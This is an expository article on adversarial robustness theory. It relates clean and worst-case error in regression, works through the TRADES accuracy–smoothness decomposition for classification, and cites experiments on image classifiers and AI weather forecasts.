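# Adversarial risk and clean risk in regression, and the TRADES decomposition that relates them

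## Regression error on ordinary and on perturbed inputs

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers, such as a car's fuel economy from its weight and engine power. A regression method fits a function to past cases with known outcomes and then applies that function to new cases. Statisticians have long judged such a function by its clean risk, which is its average error on new cases that resemble the old ones. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also studied its adversarial risk, which is its average error when an adversary may shift each new input slightly, in whichever direction increases the error most, before the function receives it. A function can have low clean risk and high adversarial risk, and much of the theory of adversarial robustness is an attempt to explain the gap between them.

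### The regression model and clean error

Write X for the input, a list of d numbers, and Y for the outcome. The Auto MPG data, a standard benchmark, can serve as an example. They cover 392 cars; X might hold a car's weight and horsepower, and Y is its fuel economy in miles per gallon. Two cars of equal weight and horsepower can still differ in fuel economy, so no function of X predicts Y exactly. The natural target is the average outcome among all cases with the same input, f(x) = E(Y | X = x), where E stands for an average over the random quantities. This is the regression function. What remains of the outcome is the noise, ξ = Y − f(X), and the model reads

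Y = f(X) + ξ, with E(ξ | X) = 0.

This form of the model assumes very little. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, define the noise as the difference between the outcome and its conditional average, so its mean is automatically zero. Its variance is σ². Stronger assumptions come later, when a theorem requires f to be smooth or linear, or large values of the noise to be rare.

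Nobody knows f. A statistician has n training pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) and builds from them an estimator f̂, a function that returns a prediction f̂(x) for any input x. Under squared loss, the cost of a prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome. The expected cost on a new pair (X, Y) splits into two parts:

Y − f̂(X) = ξ − (f̂(X) − f(X)), and therefore

E(Y − f̂(X))² = σ² + E(f̂(X) − f(X))².

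Squaring the first line also produces a cross term, −2E[ξ(f̂(X) − f(X))]. It equals zero because the noise averages to zero at every value of X and f̂ depends only on the training sample, which is independent of the new pair.

No estimator can reduce σ², the error that remains even when predicting with f itself, because the input does not fully determine the outcome. The second term, E(f̂(X) − f(X))², is the clean excess risk. It is the expected squared error on unperturbed inputs beyond σ², and it is zero only when f̂ agrees with f on essentially all inputs that occur. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) also uses "excess" to mean the expected risk minus the best possible risk, but computes it at the training inputs of a linear model. The clean excess risk is averaged over both the training sample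 and the new input, so it describes a method of estimation rather than a single fit.

### Perturbed inputs and the worst case

For every input x, the perturbation set A(x) contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. In most work, this set is a ball that contains all possible inputs within a distance r of x. The radius r measures the adversary's strength.

The choice of distance also affects which perturbations are allowed. Euclidean distance limits the combined change across all coordinates, so a large change in a car's recorded weight allows only a small change in its horsepower. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, every coordinate can change by up to r at once. Under either choice, A(x) contains x itself, because the adversary can leave the input unchanged.

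The robust excess risk is then

E sup over x′ in A(X) of (f̂(x′) − f(X))².

The supremum, "sup", is the largest value that the expression reaches as x′ ranges over the set, or the value it approaches if it never reaches a largest one. Suppose that cars with a certain weight and horsepower average 25 miles per gallon, and that the estimator predicts 26 for them. The clean squared error is then 1. Within the perturbation set, the estimator's predictions run from 24 to 29. The adversary picks the point where the prediction is 29, which raises the squared error to 16. Averaging such worst cases over inputs and training samples gives the robust excess risk. At r = 0 the set contains only the original input, so the robust excess risk equals the clean excess risk. For larger r it can never fall below the clean excess risk, because the set still contains the original input.

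The formula compares the prediction at x′ with f(X), the correct value at the original input, because the adversary has falsified the record of the car but not changed the car itself. The outcome Y does not appear in the formula, so the adversary chooses x′ without having seen it. Other definitions compare the prediction with f(x′) or let the adversary see Y, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether accuracy and robustness conflict.

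An attacker would need to know both f̂ and f to find the worst x′, and hardly any real attacker knows f. When the attacker lacks this knowledge, Peng and Yang interpret the robust excess risk as the worst degradation that could occur. In an earlier paper, *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, Peng and Yang (2025) also count natural variation as an adversary, such as changing weather that degrades a network's reading of traffic signs. Faulty sensors and rounding errors fit the same description, although they will seldom produce the worst case.

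The adversary changes only the inputs seen at prediction time, after the estimator has been fitted to clean training data. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model during training.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, measured both errors on the Auto MPG data. They trained a neural network on 300 of the cars, tested it on the other 92, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The network used weight and horsepower, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its median squared error on unperturbed test cars was lowest, at 0.595, after 30 passes through the training data. When each input could move by up to 0.1, the error of this same network more than doubled, to 1.313. Both figures compare predictions with the recorded fuel economy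 and so include the noise, which makes the second figure closely related to the robust excess risk but not equal to it. A shift of a tenth of the scale is also not especially small.

### From image classifiers to weather forecasts

The study of such perturbations began with classification, where the prediction is a category rather than a number. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, a well-known image classifier labelled a set of slightly altered pictures as ostriches, although it had classified all the originals correctly.

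A comparison in that work shows why adversarial risk is defined with a supremum rather than an average over random errors. The researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the resulting images, yet the classifier got 51% of them right. Alterations designed against a particular network had a standard deviation of about 0.06, and that network got none of the altered images right. The direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size, so a test with random noise would have greatly overstated the network's stability.

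Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of these images fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, which suggests that the weakness is not an accident of one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks have this weakness mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. They rejected early explanations based on nonlinearity and overfitting.

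Small perturbations affect regression differently from classification. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda normally leaves the correct label unchanged, so any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake. In regression, the correct answer usually changes slightly with the input. For example, a slightly heavier car should get a slightly lower prediction. Regression errors also vary in size, so one has to measure how far the adversary moves the prediction rather than just count the inputs on which it succeeds.

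Weather forecasting is a regression task in which that distance has practical consequences. The input is the present state of the atmosphere, which forecasters assemble from satellites, ground stations and balloons, always with some measurement error. The outputs are future temperatures, wind speeds and rainfall. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested Google's GenCast, then the leading forecasting model. They sampled 100 locations from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and altered the input two days before the time of the forecast. The standard deviation of the alterations was at most 0.25% of that of the "background error", the usual difference between a short-range forecast and the atmospheric state that forecasters reconstruct afterwards.

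At this limit, the forecast temperature at the chosen place could rise by 24.6 °C on average, and the wind speed, averaged over 12 hours, by 30.7 metres per second, which is hurricane strength. Forecast rainfall could rise by 221 millimetres in 12 hours. Much smaller alterations were enough for a false alarm. The temperature and wind forecasts crossed the researchers' threshold for extreme weather at about 0.08%, and the rainfall forecast crossed it below 0.05%. The same kind of alteration could also hide real events. In a replay of Hurricane Katrina, the altered forecast no longer showed the storm striking New Orleans.

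These figures measure the change in the forecast rather than its error, but for a model that forecasts well two days ahead, a shift of 24 degrees is almost entirely error. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found in *Forecasting Fails* that small perturbations of the initial conditions can push AI weather forecasts towards a target chosen in advance.

### Adversarial training

If the worst case is what matters, one can train for it. Ordinary least squares picks, from some family of functions g, the one with the smallest average squared error on the training pairs. Adversarial training first replaces every training error by its worst case within the perturbation set:

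minimise over g: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in A(Xᵢ) of (g(x′) − Yᵢ)².

This is a min-max problem, and Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) set it up in this form for linear functions in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. The inner maximum represents the adversary, who finds the most harmful version of each training input for a fixed g. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses the g with the smallest worst-case error. In practice the two steps alternate. The training program perturbs a batch of inputs against the current model, adjusts the model to reduce its error on them, and then computes new perturbations, because the old ones were computed for the model before the adjustment.

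The learner generates these perturbations from clean data to prepare for attacks on future inputs, so they are not data poisoning. The formula uses the observed outcomes Yᵢ where the robust excess risk has f, because f is unknown. Adversarial training therefore minimizes a slightly different quantity from the robust excess risk, and computes it on a finite sample.

The difficulty of the problem depends on the family of functions. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) explains that the problem is convex for linear functions, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. For neural networks, the inner maximum generally has no formula, so training programs approximate it with a few steps of gradient search. A network that withstands this approximate attack may still fail against a stronger one. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) observe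 in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that stronger attacks adapted to the defence frequently defeat defences of this kind. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) nonetheless describes adversarial training as one of the most effective and persistent defences, though more sensitive than ordinary training to settings such as the learning rate and the stopping time. TRADES, a closely related method, uses separate terms for the error on clean inputs and the change in predictions under perturbation.

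The effect of adversarial training on ordinary inputs is less clear, and the early evidence is mixed. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit classifier and brought its error on unperturbed test images below 1.2%, against about 1.6% for a comparable network with a standard penalty on large weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported a lower test error on digits. Later results were often the reverse. Javanmard and colleagues report that adversarial training typically improves accuracy on perturbed inputs but reduces it on clean ones, though they cite experiments in which it improved clean accuracy when training samples were few.

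Regression under squared loss is a good setting for comparing adversarial and clean risk, because both are averages of squared distances and one can often calculate them. Why is the worst-case error within a small radius so much larger than the ordinary error, and how much of the difference is due to the estimator? How large is the gap for a given radius, sample size and kind of function? Does lowering one risk necessarily raise the other, or does the conflict come from particular estimators, too little data, or the definition of adversarial risk?

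## Why worst-case error exceeds clean error

The robust excess risk is never below the clean excess risk, because the adversary can always leave the input unchanged. The two are equal only when, at essentially every input x, the prediction at x is as far from f(x) as the prediction at any point in A(x). A constant estimator meets this condition because the adversary cannot change its predictions, so its robust and clean excess risks are equal, however large they are.

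### The midpoint and half-width formula

The size of the gap depends on the range of predictions that the adversary can reach. Let u(x) be the largest prediction f̂(x′) within A(x) and l(x) the smallest (strictly, the supremum and the infimum). The range between them has a midpoint and a half-width:

m(x) = (u(x) + l(x))/2 and h(x) = (u(x) − l(x))/2.

The prediction farthest from f(x) lies at one end of the range. If f(x) is below the midpoint, that end is u(x), and its distance from f(x) is (m(x) − f(x)) + h(x). If f(x) is above the midpoint, the far end is l(x), at distance (f(x) − m(x)) + h(x). Both cases give the same formula:

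sup over x′ in A(x) of |f̂(x′) − f(x)| = |m(x) − f(x)| + h(x).

Peng and Yang use this identity in their proofs. Squaring it and averaging gives the robust excess risk, E(|m(X) − f(X)| + h(X))².

We can check this with the cars that average 25 miles per gallon. The estimator's predictions within the perturbation set ran from 24 to 29, so the midpoint is 26.5 and the half-width is 2.5. The midpoint is 1.5 from the truth, so the worst error is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, and its square is 16, as before. The calculation does not use the prediction for the unperturbed car, 26. If the estimator had predicted exactly 25 for that car and kept the same range around it, the clean error would have been zero and the worst error still 4.

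The half-width also sets a lower bound on the worst squared error, which is h(x)² even if the range is centred exactly on f(x). The only way to lower this bound is to make f̂ flatter across A(x), and a flatter function may follow f less closely.

There are two reasons why predictions may vary within A(x). The estimator may have wiggles that f lacks, or f itself may change from x to x′. One can separate them by adding and subtracting f(x′):

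f̂(x′) − f(x) = [f̂(x′) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)].

Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², the robust excess risk is at most

2 E sup over x′ in A(X) of (f̂(x′) − f(x′))² + 2 E sup over x′ in A(X) of (f(x′) − f(X))².

Peng and Yang derive their upper bounds from this inequality. The second term depends only on f and the perturbation set, so no estimator can reduce it.

Even a perfect estimator has worst-case error when the true function has a nonzero slope. Suppose f is a straight line with slope b, A(x) is the interval from x − r to x + r, and f̂ = f. The predictions within A(x) range from f(x) − |b|r to f(x) + |b|r, so the clean excess risk is zero and the robust excess risk is b²r². For example, suppose average fuel economy falls by 6 miles per gallon for every extra 1,000 pounds of weight, and the adversary may misstate a car's weight by up to 100 pounds. Even a statistician who knew f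 would be off by 0.6 miles per gallon in the worst case, a squared error of 0.36. Halving the radius divides the squared error by four. In linear models, the estimated slope also has error, so the calculation is longer but still exact.

The estimator's steepness also limits the gap between worst-case and clean error. If f̂ changes by at most K per unit of distance, its predictions within A(x) differ from f̂(x) by at most Kr, so the worst error is at most the clean error plus Kr. A large gap at a small radius therefore requires f̂ to be steep near many inputs. If f is smooth, most of that steepness comes from the estimator rather than from f.

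### Spikes that the clean risk hardly registers

An estimator this steep can still have a low clean risk. Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and let f = 0. Suppose the estimator predicts 0 except at ten rectangular spikes of height 1 and width 0.001, located at 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. The spikes cover 1% of the interval, so the clean excess risk is 0.01. If the noise has variance 1, the average squared error on ordinary inputs would be about 1.01 instead of 1, a difference few people would notice.

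If the adversary can move each input by up to r = 0.05, it can always reach a prediction of 1, because every point of the interval lies within 0.05 of the centre of a spike. The robust excess risk is therefore 1, a hundred times the clean excess risk. The formula gives the same value. The predictions in every perturbation set run from 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 0.5 from f(x) and the half-width is 0.5.

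A weaker adversary with r = 0.01 can still reach a spike from any input within 0.01 of the spike's edge. Each spike then affects an interval of width 0.021 instead of 0.001, so the robust excess risk is 0.21. The ratio of robust to clean excess risk also grows with the number of input variables. If square spikes of side 0.001 lie on a two-dimensional grid with spacing 0.1, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.05, the clean excess risk falls to 0.0001 while the robust excess risk is still 1.

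Worst-case error exceeds clean error because the clean risk weights each error by the share of inputs at which it occurs. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, makes this point by comparing the average squared error with the largest error anywhere, the "sup-norm". The average depends on the volume between the estimate f̂ and the true function f, so an estimator can be unstable at a particular input and still have a small average error. Under attack, an error at one point affects every input from which the adversary can reach that point. Imaizumi shows that, if the inputs have a density bounded away from zero, the average over X of the largest squared difference between f̂ and f within distance h is at least a constant times hᵈ times the largest squared difference anywhere, where hᵈ reflects the volume of the neighbourhood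 around the worst point. This lower bound does not shrink as a spike of fixed height becomes thinner, although it can be very small in high dimensions.

Peng and Yang extend the idea to a radius that shrinks exponentially in the sample size, r = exp(−n). Again X is uniform between 0 and 1, and f = 0. Suppose we start with an estimator that has the best possible clean risk and change its predictions at about exp(n) equally spaced points, for example by adding 1 at each of them. Finitely many points have total length zero, so the clean risk stays optimal. But neighbouring points are about exp(−n) apart, so every input has a changed point within the radius, and the robust excess risk does not converge to zero. With n = 10, there are about 22,000 such points and the radius is 0.000045. With n = 20, the radius is about two billionths.

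This estimator is artificial, but it shows that low clean risk does not guarantee robustness, even to small perturbations. Peng and Yang conclude that robustness may require a stronger form of convergence. They also show that fitting noisy outcomes exactly, which produces less artificial spikes, damages robustness at small radii.

### Robust excess risk and robust regret

The word "excess" needs a benchmark, and the literature uses two. The robust excess risk takes σ² as its benchmark, which is the error of f on unperturbed inputs. To see this, fix an input x and a perturbed version x′, and average over the outcomes that can occur at x:

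E[(f̂(x′) − Y)² | X = x] = (f̂(x′) − f(x))² + E(ξ² | X = x).

An adversary that has not seen Y can change only the first term on the right. The robust excess risk is therefore the expected prediction error under the most harmful such attack, minus σ². It may be impossible to reduce the error to σ² under attack, because even f has a robust excess risk of b²r² when it is a straight line with slope b and the attack radius is r.

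Robust regret subtracts the smallest adversarial risk that any function could reach, even one chosen with full knowledge of f. The noise variance cancels in the subtraction. If R(g) stands for the robust excess risk of a function g, then

robust regret of f̂ = R(f̂) − inf over all g of R(g).

Adversarial risk minus σ² is always at least as large as clean risk minus σ². Robust regret, however, can be larger or smaller than the clean excess risk, which we can prove with a striped regression function. Let f alternate between +1 and −1 on stripes of equal width, no wider than r, and let X be uniform over an even number of stripes. The adversary can then reach a stripe of the opposite sign from every input.

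The function f̂ = f has a clean excess risk of 0. But where the truth is +1, the adversary can find a prediction of −1, and vice versa, so the worst error is 2 everywhere and the robust excess risk is 4. The function f̂ = 0 is off by 1 at every input, with or without an attack, so both of its risks are 1.

No function has a robust excess risk below 1. To prove this, we can pair each input x in a positive stripe with the input y one stripe-width away in a negative stripe. The adversary can present y whether the original input is x or y, because y is within r of x. Whatever a function g predicts at y, the prediction's distances from +1 and −1 add up to at least 2, so the average of their squares is at least 1. The worst-case errors at x and y are at least as large as these distances. Since the pairs cover all the inputs, R(g) ≥ 1, and the zero function attains this bound.

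Functions between these two extremes, which scale f down by a factor c between 0 and 1, have a clean excess risk of (1 − c)² and a robust excess risk of (1 + c)²:

| Estimator | Clean excess risk | Robust excess risk | Robust regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f̂ = f | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| f̂ = f/2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| f̂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When f̂ = f, the regret exceeds the clean excess risk, and when f̂ = 0, the clean excess risk is larger. Accuracy and robustness conflict here because an input that arrives in a negative stripe may have started in a positive one. Since f is known, the conflict does not come from scarce data or a poor method. A similar striped pattern, with labels in place of numbers, produces the conflict in classification.

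For the straight line, the most accurate function, f, is also the most robust. Let X be uniform on an interval whose length is a multiple of 4r, and pair each input x with x + 2r. The adversary can present x + r for either of them. The true values differ by 2|b|r, so by the same argument no function has a robust excess risk below b²r². This is f's robust excess risk, so its robust regret is zero. In the striped example, by contrast, three quarters of f's robust excess risk could be avoided by giving up some clean accuracy.

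Peng and Yang point out that the comparison between f̂ and f is also asymmetric. Suppose the narrow spikes of the earlier example belong to f, and the estimator f̂ is the zero function. The estimator's clean and robust excess risks are both 0.01. An estimator that reproduces the spikes perfectly has a clean excess risk of 0 but a robust excess risk of 1.

In their paper on the largest error over all inputs, Peng and Yang give a formula for the best function when f is known. A defender who receives x′ knows only that the original input lies within the adversary's reach. The best prediction is halfway between the largest and smallest values of f among those possible originals, and the smallest possible loss is half the largest gap between those two values over all x′. For the stripes, this gives the zero function with a loss of 1. For a straight line with slope b, it gives f itself away from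 the ends of the interval, with a loss of |b|r. If f has a jump, the loss stays above zero at every positive radius.

Average squared error depends on how often each value occurs, so the halfway rule does not carry over unchanged. If the positive stripes are nine times as wide as the negative ones and every perturbation set still contains both, predicting 0 everywhere has a robust excess risk of 1. Predicting 0.8 everywhere reduces it to 0.36, because the larger errors fall on only a tenth of the inputs.

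A method can therefore minimise adversarial risk and still fail to recover f. Imaizumi proves that this can happen in ordinary adversarial training. For some choice of noise, true function, input distribution and radius, the clean squared distance between the trained function and f stays above a fixed positive constant with probability at least one half, however large the sample. The training procedure moves the input to x′ but keeps the outcome recorded at Xᵢ, which biases the fit. Imaizumi corrects this by replacing that outcome with a preliminary estimate of the outcome at x′, such as an average over nearby training points. With a suitable preliminary estimate, the trained network's largest error over all inputs converges to zero.

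### Bounds on regret for trained networks

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, study "adversarial excess risk", a quantity close to robust regret. It is the adversarial risk of a trained network minus the smallest adversarial risk within a reference class, which contains all functions with a given degree of smoothness α and all networks of the kind used in training. Because the class leaves out some functions, adversarial excess risk can be smaller than the full robust regret. Their adversary also sees the outcome Y before choosing x′. "Misspecified" means that f need not itself be a network.

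Adversarial training can be applied to networks whose weights are constrained so that the output changes by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. One bound on the adversarial excess risk of these networks is the sum of a generalisation error, which comes from having a finite sample, and an approximation error, which comes from using networks to represent other functions. A larger K reduces the approximation error but lets the adversary move predictions further.

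For squared loss, Liu and colleagues balance these effects by letting K grow with the sample size. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the adversarial excess risk is then at most

n^(−2α/(2d+5α)) + n^((d+1)/(2d+5α)) · r.

The factor in front of r is the same power of n as K. With two inputs and α = 2, the bound becomes n^(−2/7) + n^(3/14) · r. At n = 10,000 and r = 0.01, the two terms are equal, at about 0.07 each. For a fixed radius, the second term grows with the sample size, so the bound eventually becomes too large to be useful. The network's true error need not grow with more data, because an upper bound can be far above it.

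The same caution applies to what the work implies about accuracy. Liu and colleagues prove an identical bound for the network's clean squared distance from f, and a similar one for the clean excess risk under other losses. Both bounds increase with r. In the 2023 version, they presented this as showing that "adversarial robustness can hurt accuracy", although they acknowledged that a complete analysis would need lower bounds. The journal version, *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), no longer has that phrase as a section heading. It also allows unbounded outcomes, if very large values are rare, and bounds the expected adversarial excess risk.

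The journal version leaves open how tight the bounds are. Liu and colleagues note that the best rate for clean data, n^(−2α/(d+2α)), is a valid but trivial lower bound on adversarial risk, because adversarial risk is never below clean risk. In the example with two inputs, this rate is n^(−2/3), or about 0.002 at n = 10,000, far below 0.07. The argument holds for error measured against σ² but not for regret, since the zero function in the striped example has a clean excess risk of 1 and a regret of 0.

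## The TRADES objective in classification

A classifier is either right or wrong about an input, so its worst-case error is easier to decompose than a squared distance. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split this error into the mistakes a classifier makes on unperturbed inputs and the additional mistakes an adversary causes. They based a training method on this split, called TRADES ("TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization").

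### Natural error and boundary error

Let Y now be a label, either +1 or −1. The classifier computes a score g(x) and predicts the label with the same sign as the score. A prediction is correct when g(X)Y is positive. Zhang and colleagues define three error rates:

- The natural error is the probability that the classifier is wrong at the unperturbed input, so that g(X)Y ≤ 0.
- The robust error is the probability that it is wrong somewhere in the perturbation set, so that g(x′)Y ≤ 0 for some x′ in A(X).
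- The boundary error is the probability that it is right at X but wrong at some x′ in A(X).

The robust error equals the natural error plus the boundary error. If the classifier is wrong at X, the adversary succeeds without changing the input. If it is right at X, the adversary must move the input across the decision boundary, to a point where the score has the opposite sign. These cases are mutually exclusive and cover every success, so their probabilities add. Squared errors do not split this way, because squaring a sum produces a cross term.

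Zhang and colleagues give a classification counterpart to the striped regression function. They let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and divide the interval into stripes of width r, whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. The Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label at every input, predicts each stripe's label. It makes no natural errors, but the adversary can always move an input into a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong on half the inputs, but no adversary can change its predictions.

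| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always positive | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2, by the same pairing argument as in the regression example.

The conflict depends on the width of the stripes. If each stripe were 20r wide, the adversary could fool the Bayes classifier only on inputs within r of an edge, which are about a tenth of the total. The Bayes classifier would be more accurate and more robust than the constant one.

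### Surrogate losses and the upper bound

These error rates are hard to minimise directly. A small change in a network's weights usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide training. Finding the classifier with the fewest training mistakes is also NP-hard in general, even without an adversary. Training programs therefore minimise a surrogate loss φ, a function of the margin m = g(X)Y that falls as the margin grows. Examples are the hinge loss, max(1 − m, 0), and the exponential loss, e^(−m).

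A low surrogate loss is useful only if it leads to few mistakes, and the condition for this is classification calibration. Let η be the probability of the label +1 at some input. The average loss of a score s at that input is ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s). The loss is calibrated if, whenever η differs from 1/2, the lowest average loss among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest among all scores.

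Suppose η = 0.8. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1, with an average loss of 0.4. Among scores that are zero or negative, the best is 0, with an average loss of 1. Choosing the wrong sign therefore adds at least 0.6 to the loss and raises the error rate by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. In general, under the hinge loss, a classifier's natural error exceeds the smallest possible natural error by no more than its loss exceeds the smallest possible loss.

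For other losses, the excess natural error is at most ψ⁻¹ of the excess loss, where ψ is a function that Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe introduced in 2006. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), which gives a weaker guarantee. An excess exponential loss of 0.02 ensures only that the excess error is below about 0.20.

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues extends this guarantee to attacks. Write R(g) for the expected surrogate loss on clean inputs and R* for its smallest possible value. For every distribution, every score function g and every λ > 0, the robust error of g minus the smallest possible natural error is at most

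ψ⁻¹(R(g) − R*) + E max over x′ in A(X) of φ(g(X)g(x′)/λ).

The expression has an accuracy term, which follows from calibration, and a smoothness term, which bounds the boundary error. To derive the smoothness term, Zhang and colleagues start from the boundary error and drop the requirement that the classifier be right at X, which can only raise the probability. This leaves the probability that the adversary can give g(x′) the opposite sign from g(X). When the signs differ, the product g(X)g(x′) is negative, and the hinge, exponential and similar losses are at least 1 for negative inputs. The expected loss is therefore at least as large as this probability. Dropping the requirement also removes the label Y, which is why TRADES compares the output at x′ with the output at X.

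The benchmark in this theorem is the smallest natural error, so the quantity the theorem bounds resembles the robust excess risk rather than the robust regret. In the striped example, this quantity is at least 1/2 for every classifier.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the bound is tight in one sense. For any calibrated loss that tends to zero at large margins, and any target θ between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues construct a distribution, a score function and a λ for which the robust error exceeds the smallest natural error by exactly θ and the surrogate loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest value that the bound permits. Therefore, no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions and classifiers.

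However, the construction has only two possible inputs, and the classifier predicts −1 at both, so its boundary error is zero. A small enough λ then makes the smoothness term vanish. This shows that the accuracy term is tight, which was essentially known from ordinary classification, but it does not show that the smoothness term is close to the boundary error when the boundary error is positive.

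Zhang and colleagues compared the two sides of the bound numerically for a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s. They found a difference of 0.006 to 0.007, which they described as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to approximate.

### The training objective and the algorithm

If the bound is small, so is the robust error, and this suggests minimising the bound. Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to make up for it. The result is the TRADES risk:

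minimise over g: E[φ(g(X)Y) + max over x′ in A(X) of φ(g(X)g(x′)/λ)].

The accuracy term favours correct predictions on clean inputs. The smoothness term favours scores that keep their sign across the perturbation set, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and smoothness. For scores of a fixed size, a very large λ brings g(X)g(x′)/λ close to zero for every x′ the adversary can choose, so the smoothness term is almost constant and only accuracy matters. As λ approaches zero, the loss for two scores with the same sign becomes negligible, while the hinge loss for opposite signs grows without limit. In the striped example, the solution tends to the Bayes classifier as λ grows and to the always-positive classifier as λ shrinks.

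With more than two classes, a network outputs a probability for each class, and the objective becomes

E[L(g(X), Y) + (1/λ) max over x′ in A(X) of L(g(X), g(x′))].

The accuracy term is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Practitioners use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for the smoothness term, as in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training. If the network gives class i a probability of pᵢ at X and qᵢ at x′, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Many researchers write β for 1/λ, so a larger β puts more weight on smoothness.

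Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a batch of training images and makes a copy of each, with a little random noise. Without the noise, the copy and the original would produce the same output. The divergence would be at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, and the search could not start.
2. It computes how the divergence between the two outputs depends on each pixel of the copy, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it. If the copy has left the perturbation set, the program moves it back to the nearest allowed image. It repeats this several times. For the photographs in the 2019 experiments, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of 0.007 and a radius of 0.031, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.
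3. It adds the cross-entropy of the original images to 1/λ times the divergence between originals and copies.
4. It changes the network's weights by one gradient step to reduce this sum, and moves on to the next batch.

Ordinary adversarial training, in the form Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, instead minimises E max φ(g(x′)Y). The inner maximisation searches for the image x′ with the lowest classifier score for the correct label, and the objective has no separate term for clean images.

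The difference matters most when the network is wrong. Suppose it classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog with 90% confidence. Ordinary adversarial training searches for a change to the image that makes "cat" even less likely, then updates the weights to make "cat" more likely. TRADES searches for any change away from the current output, including one towards "cat", and the smoothness term penalises that change. Only the accuracy term pulls the network towards the right answer. When the network classifies an image correctly and very confidently, the two methods do nearly the same thing.

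Keeping the terms separate lets one adjust their balance, and the smoothness term can also use unlabelled images because it needs no labels. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the TRADES risk lies between the ordinary adversarial risk and 1 + 2β times that risk, if both losses use a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and β is at least 1. At β = 6 the factor is 13, a bound loose enough that different networks may minimise the two risks.

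### The experiments of 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The adversary could change every pixel by up to 0.031, just under 8 of the 255 brightness levels. It had full access to the network and used projected gradient descent, a step-by-step search like the one in training, except that it tries to raise the loss on the correct label. The figures below are for attacks of 20 steps. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies, which estimates the boundary error from below.

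| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Boundary error, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training with random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% | 94.49% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |

At 1/λ = 1, TRADES was slightly more accurate than ordinary adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. At 1/λ = 6, its accuracy was 2.4 points lower than ordinary adversarial training on clean images and 9.6 points higher under attack. All three adversarially trained networks were considerably less accurate on clean images than an undefended network of the same design, which reached 95.29%.

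Stability training, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016, also penalises differences between the outputs for an image and an altered copy, but the alteration is random noise. It gave almost no protection here, so the inner search is essential to TRADES.

A longer, 1,000-step attack lowered the accuracy of the 1/λ = 6 network only to 56.43%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, TRADES and ordinary adversarial training had nearly the same accuracy under a 40-step attack with a radius of 0.3 (96.07% and 96.01%). Zhang and colleagues also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge with an entry based on TRADES, against about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers had to perturb images 11.41% further to fool their entry than to fool the runner-up.

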